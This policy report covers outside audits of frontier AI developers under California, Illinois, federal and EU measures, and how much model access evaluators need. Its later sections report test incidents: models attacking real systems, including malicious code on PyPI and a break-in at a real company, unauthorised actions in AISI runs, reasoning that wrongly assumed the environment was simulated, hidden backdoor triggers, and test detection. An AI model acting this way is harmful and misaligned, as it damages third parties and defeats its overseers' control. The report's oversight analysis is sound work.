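No measure of the worst AI risks is as good as the accident rate is for cars, either. A government can compare two car regulators after a year of traffic, but it can't wait for a biological attack to find out which AI regulator was careless. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could test a regulator's methods directly, for example by trying to break into systems it had approved. They accept that this takes technical expertise, so a regulatory market would still need skilled public staff.

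The main criticism, made in LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. The paper directs this criticism at a family of proposals for independent verification organisations, including California's. LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

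Clark and Hadfield anticipated this danger and cite credit rating agencies as a serious example. Investors paid the agencies to assess how risky bonds were until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. American financial rules increasingly relied on these ratings, but the government did little to supervise the agencies, and for years the law barred the securities regulator from regulating their methods. The 2008 financial crisis showed that many of the ratings on mortgage-backed securities were far too high. Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators may compete by lowering their standards unless a well-funded public body watches them closely.

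Clark and Hadfield also give a more hopeful example, in which regulators from several countries recognise private organisations to audit makers of medical devices. The makers pay for the audits, and officials observe some of them to check the auditors' work. The number of participating makers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say how well the scheme worked. These audits cover how a company manages quality, which is close to the governance work that Stein and colleagues would leave to private auditors.

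Clark and Hadfield argue that a regulatory market could make supervision easier, because a government might have to watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, because a government could watch the developers directly. There may be only about six of them, the number Stein and colleagues assumed. Clark and Hadfield also warn that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, notes that the number of regulators could depend on whether people leave AI companies to found new regulators or existing institutions divide the work.

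Security requirements would make it still harder for new regulators to enter the market. Leicht's *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, a response to a similar proposal, points out that a government might require private regulators to protect developers' secrets to a standard that a small new firm might not be able to afford. Fathom, a nonprofit, campaigns for licensed verifiers, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* accepts part of this argument. Fathom wants compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for other harms to people and property, and thinks competition suits the voluntary system better.

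A small market would also weaken the government's main threat, which is to take away a licence. If only two firms could test frontier models and one did careless work, revoking its licence would leave the other to test every developer's models. The remaining firm might not have enough staff, so officials might let the careless one carry on.

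## What the laws and bills of 2026 require

As of December 2026, Illinois was the only American state with a law requiring frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and its audits begin in 2028. California had passed laws on who may audit AI but did not require any developer to hire an auditor. A bill in Congress would require auditors to answer a harder question than Illinois does. The European Union already has the legal power to examine models itself or appoint experts to do so.

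The American measures build on laws that require developers to describe their own safety practices. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies some power to check. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both laws require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins regards this as a commitment the company writes for itself rather than a duty to be audited. A company that hardly used third parties could presumably comply by saying so.

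### Who may audit in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. They create two tiers, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Everyone who does a certain kind of audit will have to register with the state. An auditor can also choose to apply for recognition as an independent verification organisation (IVO).

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must tell the agency which laws it audits under, which standards it applies, and why it thinks its methods are reliable. The agency publishes most of this and gives the public a way to report misconduct. Auditors must assemble teams with the skills for each job, but they do not have to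 pass an examination to register.

An audit is covered if it checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would count. A team that measures how well a model can hack, without judging the company's compliance, probably would not be doing a covered audit and could do that work without registering.

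The main independence rules for registered auditors are:

- The auditor may have no financial, business or employment relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as one.
- The auditor may not examine its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who held significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months.
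- People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are doing it.

Legislators weakened the last of these rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apply for a job there the day after finishing, and an auditor who hopes to do so has a reason to be agreeable during the audit.

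Neither law gives an auditor a right to see anything. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the evidence, systems or access available, such as a company's refusal to show its test records. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so the public may never learn of the refusal.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up the optional tier. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes it as a framework for organisations that can test frontier models before release, but only if a developer invites them. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), says that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or offer AI in California.

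The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an IVO must show. It must consider the applicant's expertise in assessing AI risks, its staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of control by the company it would examine. That company may pay the IVO at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help shape the criteria for the organisations that may examine them. Their knowledge is useful, but the agency will have to guard against criteria that mainly suit the companies.

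An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must also work out how to suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. These rules give the state more control over IVOs than over whether an examination happens.

### What an audit is worth in court

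A company might still hire an auditor to protect itself from lawsuits, and SB 813 would once have given it a strong reason to. Suppose a model helped cause a fire and the building's owner sued the developer. Under the first version of the bill that dealt with AI, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that a state-approved private body had certified the model. Under a later version, certification would only have led the court to assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the owner would have had to overcome that assumption.

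Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit done under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can weigh it with the other evidence. According to Mondaq's analysis, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. An audit could also work against the developer if its report listed a serious fault that the developer ignored, because the owner of the burnt building could use the report in court.

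This largely avoids the danger the Center for Democracy and Technology described, which is an audit system that protects companies more than the public. It also leaves careful developers with less to gain from volunteering.

Legislators also removed a proposed state commission. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version, sponsored by Fathom, would have had the commission write two sets of standards for assessing AI, one for minimum compliance with California law and the other for more demanding safety practices. The final law instead tells the agency to draw on existing standards when it sets criteria for auditors, so California will set its requirements for IVOs before it decides how safe a model should be.

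### Newsom's order and the November report

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the agency to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029, the date fixed by AB 1405, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

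The order placed no new duties on developers, but it directed the agency to draw up proposals for them. By 16 November 2026, the agency had to advise the governor on whether to make large developers admit IVOs to their laboratories for periodic audits, and whether to require independent verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check on an ongoing basis.

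*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is a set of nonbinding recommendations. California cannot use it to send an auditor to a developer or shut down a model.

If legislators adopted the recommendations, California would have a much stronger system than it has now. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals, under which the state would set baseline safety standards and developers would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and carry out continuing assessments. They would have "sufficient" access to models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. The meaning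 of "sufficient" is as unsettled as the meaning of "appropriate" access under the European code.

According to the governor's announcement, the baseline standards apply to all AI companies, but Anadolu reports that they apply only to major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to specify which companies are covered, because continuous outside testing could be very expensive for a small company.

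Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report, and the plan has much in common with the regulatory markets she and Jack Clark proposed. But it may give the state more control over who audits developers. CalMatters reports that the experts suggest California consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Hadfield and Clark would let companies choose their regulator. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill.

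Developers would probably still pay for audits. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. It would support other people's access to computing rather than fund the audits.

The proposed shutdown power would let officials respond to an alarming test result by ordering a developer to halt a model, if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, without prior court review, but the developer could ask for an injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

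The report covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later. That is plausible for some harms, but someone who can test a model for weapons knowledge may know little about children's mental health.

Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That phrase does not include compulsory verification. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify* before he joined the company, was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. He did not say Anthropic supported every proposal.

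### Illinois requires an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A heavily funded laboratory that had trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing would be exempt. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the part of the law on safety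 frameworks.

That part of the law also requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An auditor would therefore have reason to ask about unreleased models like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois does not license or register auditors, but it sets three conditions. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings.

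The ban on financial interests clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban excludes one that has accepted a large gift of computing credits, because the act does not define "financial interest." The act allows ordinary fees, even if they make up most of the auditor's income.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important failures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

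The developer makes these redactions, and may use them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify them as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so they could learn no more than the public does. The auditor has no statutory right to object publicly to a redaction, whereas METR can do so at Anthropic.

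A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The fine would be negligible for larger developers, though the publicity might concern them. Failing to follow the framework carries the same penalties, so an auditor's report of such a failure could give the attorney general a reason to act.

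### Would the Illinois auditor see the model?

The Illinois auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The clause does not mention the model. Legislators seem to have had documents in mind, because the developer may impose security measures that include limits on taking notes, copying materials and removing them from the building.

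The auditor's task also lends itself to reviewing documents. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing each new model's knowledge of biological weapons with fifty multiple-choice questions. The auditor can confirm from the records that the company asked the questions and acted on the score. The company has then followed its framework, even if the questions are a very poor measure of the danger.

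However, an auditor could argue for testing the model. The audit covers the whole section on frameworks, which also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company claims that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, the auditor may need to try the model to check. The company could reply that the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that its own records are enough to show the claim was reasonable.

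No auditor will need to have this argument until 2028. Even then, an auditor who wants to be hired again might not press it. Illinois could avoid the problem by amending the act to say when an auditor may test the model.

In Illinois, a large developer must publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, before or when it releases the model. The developer could truthfully report that they took no part, so the kind of evaluation that METR or Apollo Research does remains voluntary, even though the annual audit is compulsory.

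Other states may take up parts of this. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license independent auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) in July 2026.

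According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would require licensed, independent IVOs to assess whether each very large developer has a safety framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. In the example of the fifty questions, an Illinois auditor could stop after confirming that the company had asked them, but a federal IVO would have to decide whether fifty were enough.

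CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the IVO would have to find the company's protocols rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at "acceptable levels". This is hard to judge, because two competent experts could agree on how a model behaves and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Deciding how much risk to accept is partly a political choice, of the kind Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should make. King likes the bill because it does not fix technical standards in law. Leaving them out would let methods improve but would also leave a lot to the IVO's judgement.

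An IVO could hardly make this judgement from public documents, so the audit duty implies some access to private ones. The IVO may also need to test the model, since a framework can look adequate on paper but rely on safeguards that are easy to defeat. Proposals of this type usually let the developer choose and pay the IVO, which LawAI criticizes, although licensing would at least limit the choice.

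The bill covers developers based on how much they invest in AI research and development, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This could cover well-funded laboratories without sales, which Illinois leaves out. It would exempt a large company that earns billions from other products but does little frontier research.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that the company supports the requirement for independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work. The company has not endorsed the whole bill, which would also require developers to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents.

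In September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Developers and states also care whether a federal law would pre-empt (override) state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft included a three-year pre-emption clause. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praises it for setting uniform standards in place of separate rules in fifty states. If Congress passed a clause like the one in the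 June draft, it could suspend Illinois's audits before they began or soon after.

The June draft would at least have replaced them with a stronger duty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the draft would have required audits twice a year by state-licensed IVOs and protected the IVOs from some legal liability. That protection might encourage auditors to write harsh reports without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. Depending on its terms, it might also protect a careless auditor from lawsuits by people harmed by a model the auditor had approved.

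A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal law must require independent audits at least substantially as strict as the state's, so one that required only transparency reports would not qualify. Congress could still override the Illinois act directly.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials a stronger right of access than any of the American measures. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after a warning from the panel of independent scientific experts that advises it.

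The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel. The developer has no say in choosing the experts and does not pay them. This is close to what Stein and colleagues recommend for sensitive tests.

Article 92 explicitly lets the Commission demand access to the model through an application programming interface, which lets other software use the model, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. The Commission has to give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

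The Commission does not have to evaluate anyone, however, so a European developer might never receive a request under Article 92, whereas Illinois will require an audit every year even if officials have no suspicions. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its Article 92 power. It could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

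The Code of Practice covers more routine evaluation, and developers can sign it to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety commitments apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

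The code has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that meets the code's conditions for comparison. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception accounts for the scarcity of qualified evaluators.

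The first exception is more worrying because the developer itself compares the new model with an old one. A company that wrongly believed its new model was no more dangerous would skip the outside test most likely to correct that belief. Boeing misjudged MCAS similarly. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning and check it under Article 92, but it first has to notice that something may be wrong.

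### The measures compared

In December 2026, none of the American laws described here required a frontier developer to admit an outside auditor. The table summarizes each measure, including those still proposed. The FRONTIER Act's entries on choice and payment follow the usual pattern for such schemes.

| Measure | Must the developer be examined? | Must it grant access? | Who chooses the examiner? | Who pays? | Status in December 2026 |
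|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No, but an auditor must report important gaps in access | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Law. Order N-9-26 requires IVO criteria by May 2027 and a register by December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits starts in 2029 |
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Yes, throughout training, development and deployment | Yes, "sufficient" model access | Undecided, possibly the state | Developer, with a surcharge | Recommendations only |
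| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Yes to necessary materials, unclear for the model | Developer | Developer | Law. Audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for very large developers | Implied by the audit duty | Probably the developer, from licensed IVOs | Probably the developer | Bill, pending in House committee when last recorded in September |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the Commission decides to | Yes, including to the model | Commission | Public budget | Law, enforceable since August 2026. Use unclear |
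| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, at an "appropriate" level | Developer | Normally the developer | In effect, but signing is voluntary |

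## How much access private evaluators can safely be given

A law can guarantee an evaluator "sufficient" or "appropriate" access without specifying how deep into the company that access goes. Deeper access supports firmer conclusions, but it could expose the model's weights, trade secrets, and a list of the model's most dangerous capabilities. Some people conclude that if private evaluators can't keep all this secure, government should run the tests that need the deepest access.

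That argument holds only if private evaluators are a serious security risk and government testers are a smaller one. So far there is little evidence for the first claim and even less for the second.

### What counts as access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. A company can give evaluators a lot of one and little of another.

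Black-box access, in this broad definition, includes versions of the model without safeguards and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because neither shows the evaluator what is happening inside the model. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also retrain the model on new data, change how it picks each word, and see the probability of each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and alter all of the model's internal activity, retrain it towards any goal, and test its safety filters separately.

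Seeing the model's probabilities helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model names a dangerous chemical once in every 1,000 attempts at a question. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator could read off the 0.1%. Such rare behaviour matters because if a million customers asked the same question, the model would give the dangerous answer about 1,000 times.

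An evaluator might want information about the training data, the settings and tools the model runs with, and the company's own tests and safeguards. Companies can disclose each of these in more or less detail. For example, when METR asked about OpenAI's internal results, OpenAI once confirmed only that they did not contradict METR's findings. A more open company could describe its methods and sample sizes, or share full transcripts. Transcripts could show whether a model failed a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because the company tested it badly.

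Time is often the scarcest of the three. The European code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed, so they mostly find obvious problems. But a longer evaluation may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the version tested differs from the one the company sells.

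Extensive access in one area only partly makes up for limited access in another. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, an evaluator with only black-box access would struggle to discover this, even if they could read the whole training set. An evaluator given a thousand pages of documents can't do much with them in three days.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, which describe what an evaluator receives. These levels differ from the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much an auditor must take on trust to reach a conclusion.

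| Access level | Model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Mostly outlines, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Adds the company's testing methods and technical settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" | Large jumps in capability |
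| AL3 | White-box | Adds full test reports, a breakdown of the training data and internal access rules for staff | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

The code does not mention these levels. It lets "appropriate" access mean any of the three standards in the table, and Charnock and colleagues worked out which level matches which standard. They count the least restricted versions of a model and its written reasoning as part of the minimum, partly because the code already requires developers to give outside evaluators both for monitoring after release, so providing them before release should add little risk or cost.

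A developer could read the code differently, and the researchers warn that even following best practice may not be enough to comply. On their reading, the few days evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall short of AL1. The code also defines best practice partly by what developers accept among themselves, which gives them some influence over the standard they have to meet.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without much security risk. AL3 is more experimental. In January 2026, they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

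### One question at each level

A hacking test that went wrong in 2026 shows what each level of access might add. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed the code. Did it attack real systems because it thought they were part of a simulation?

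The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) at first largely accepted that explanation. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. The company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Anthropic did this work itself, but its methods can be sorted by the access an outsider would need to use them.

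At AL1, an evaluator could read the model's reasoning. An evaluator that also had the transcript could rerun the model from partway through with the evidence changed. Anthropic did this and found that making the internet look more real barely changed the model's behaviour, and that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider could conclude from this that a sincere mistake was a poor explanation for the attack.

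An evaluator with AL2 access could use the probabilities to estimate how likely the model was to continue the attack, with fewer reruns. Retraining the model might also show how easily the behaviour could be brought out or removed. Neither method would directly show whether the model's written reasoning was honest.

At AL3, evaluators can check that by comparing what the model wrote with its internal activity. Anthropic made this comparison and found only weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. It also looked for a cause in the training, as an outsider with AL3 information might, and found no single cause.

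In this case, most of the evidence came from black-box methods. Those methods required the full transcript, though, and Charnock and colleagues count transcripts of a company's own tests as AL3 information. An evaluator might therefore learn more from AL1 access to the model with AL3 information than from AL3 access with AL1 information. This is only one case, and techniques for reading a model's internal activity are still immature. In studies of models with public weights, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning alone missed.

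METR has since agreed to investigate the incident. Anthropic planned to let METR run the relevant models and read all the transcripts, and has allowed its own employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, twice the minimum in the European code.

### What could go wrong

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security risks in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They wrote it after three online workshops between October and December 2025, and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

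The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models (those without public weights). It excludes government regulators, so it cannot show whether a government office would protect a developer's secrets better than a private evaluator would. The table lists the paper's seven risks and some of the safeguards it proposes.

| Risk | What might happen | Some proposed safeguards |
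|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Sealed environments that nothing can leave, and reviews of what evaluators did |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Information limited to what the task requires |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model so that it misbehaves for later users | None listed separately |
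| Jailbreaks | Someone finds a way around the safeguards and exploits it | Time-limited access and agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Accidental exposure | Someone mislays or publishes sensitive material | Secure handling, staff training and a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's own security |
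| Access persistence | A login still works after the evaluation ends | Logins that expire automatically |

Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. They rate permission to change a model's internals worst, scoring it high for manipulation, jailbreaks and lingering access, among other risks. Oddly, the paper's list of safeguards has no entry for manipulation. A developer could avoid much of that risk by giving evaluators a separate copy of the model that is never released.

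Merely asking a model questions also carries risks. The paper rates the risk of jailbreaks as high and the risk of theft as medium, since someone could use the answers to train an imitation. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. The paper calls them indicative and says that some of the threats are hypothetical.

The paper adopts the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but puts a model's raw written reasoning at AL2, whereas they put it at AL1. A contract that promised only "AL1 access" could therefore lead a developer and an evaluator to disagree about whether the evaluator may read that reasoning. The Mythos 5 investigation began with such reasoning. Until everyone uses the same definitions, a law or contract would do better to list what the evaluator gets than to name an access level.

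### Letting evaluators in without giving everything away

A developer can allow white-box testing while keeping the model's weights on its own servers. The evaluator sends instructions remotely and receives only the results. For instance, an evaluator might ask for the model's internal activity on 500 questions.

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can still learn something about its architecture. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary before choosing one, and it calculates those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. With enough sets of scores, an outsider can work out how long that list is. A developer can guard against this by limiting the number of requests and looking for suspicious patterns. But a developer that watches every request also learns what the evaluator is testing, and could train the next model to pass. One answer is to give the logs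 to a security team and withhold them from the people who build the models.

The evaluator can instead work on site, using the company's computers, as METR did at OpenAI and now does at Anthropic. Sensitive documents can stay in a reading room, and the company can escort visitors. This makes leaks less likely but takes up company employees' time, and a small evaluator may not be able to spare staff for weeks in another city.

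Secure enclaves may eventually offer a better compromise. These are sealed computing environments where a test can run without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Developers can also vet the evaluator's staff and give each person a temporary account limited to what their job requires. It is harder to stop staff from carrying knowledge between developers. An evaluator who has seen how one company solved a training problem may unintentionally give a rival a useful hint. Assigning separate teams to separate developers reduces that risk but makes it harder to notice when two companies have the same problem.

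Limits on publication keep dangerous details private. An evaluator can report that a filter failed without explaining how to get around it. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. But a company could use a broad secrecy clause to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. METR's right to say publicly whether a redaction was justified gives some protection against this.

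All these measures take time to negotiate, which is hard on small evaluators. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) suggested that government could help by clarifying how much access evaluators need and what safeguards should come with it. That would give government a role even where private evaluators do the testing.

### Leaks and accidents so far

Neither the RUSI paper nor the one by Charnock and colleagues cites a case in which an outside evaluator leaked a closed frontier model's weights or trade secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because few evaluators have had deep access and companies don't always announce leaks.

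The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers and given the researchers remote access, they would have had no copy that could leak.

In a more recent breach, in April 2026, members of a private online group got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor or as one, and that they apparently did nothing worse than build simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to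 Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Neither account describes the contractor as an evaluator, but an evaluator's login could be misused in the same way.

There is much better evidence that a model may do harm while someone is testing it, a danger that has little to do with secrets. The Mythos 5 attack was one of four incidents in a testing environment built by Irregular. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the environment had internet access. Anthropic also failed to notice the problem for months, so the private evaluator was not solely to blame.

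Government testers had a similar accident. The British institute AISI gives models access to the open internet, with some safety filters off, to see whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks, according to its *Incident Report*. In July, agents in one of its tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

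OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test earlier that month. Within a few months, a developer, a private evaluator and a public institute had all failed to contain models they were testing. These incidents don't support the idea that testing becomes safe once government staff do it. They also don't show which of the three organizations is safest, because each ran different tests and looked for problems in different ways.

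Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and by the end of August it had resumed them under new conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these conditions. Evaluators should normally cut the test environment off from the internet and check that it is cut off before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, tell it exactly which systems it may attack, and monitor it live so that they can stop a run that goes out of bounds. A law could require both public and private testers to do all of this.

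### Which tests need classified knowledge

The remaining argument for keeping the deepest tests inside government is that some of them depend on state secrets. The argument is good, but it applies to a fairly small group of tests, and some of those do not need the deepest access to a model.

If a model produces what looks like a design for a nuclear warhead, only someone who knows what a workable design looks like can say how dangerous the answer is. Governments keep that knowledge secret, but an official who has it needs only black-box access to read the model's answer. An evaluator checking whether a model behaves better when it detects a test may need white-box access, but no state secrets. The weights and architecture involved are commercial secrets, which a government employee has no special right to see unless a law grants one.

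Most questions about deception, reckless behaviour, automated AI research and a company's safety procedures are also unclassified. Much of the work on hacking is too, unless testers want to know, for example, whether a model can copy a particular foreign government's methods.

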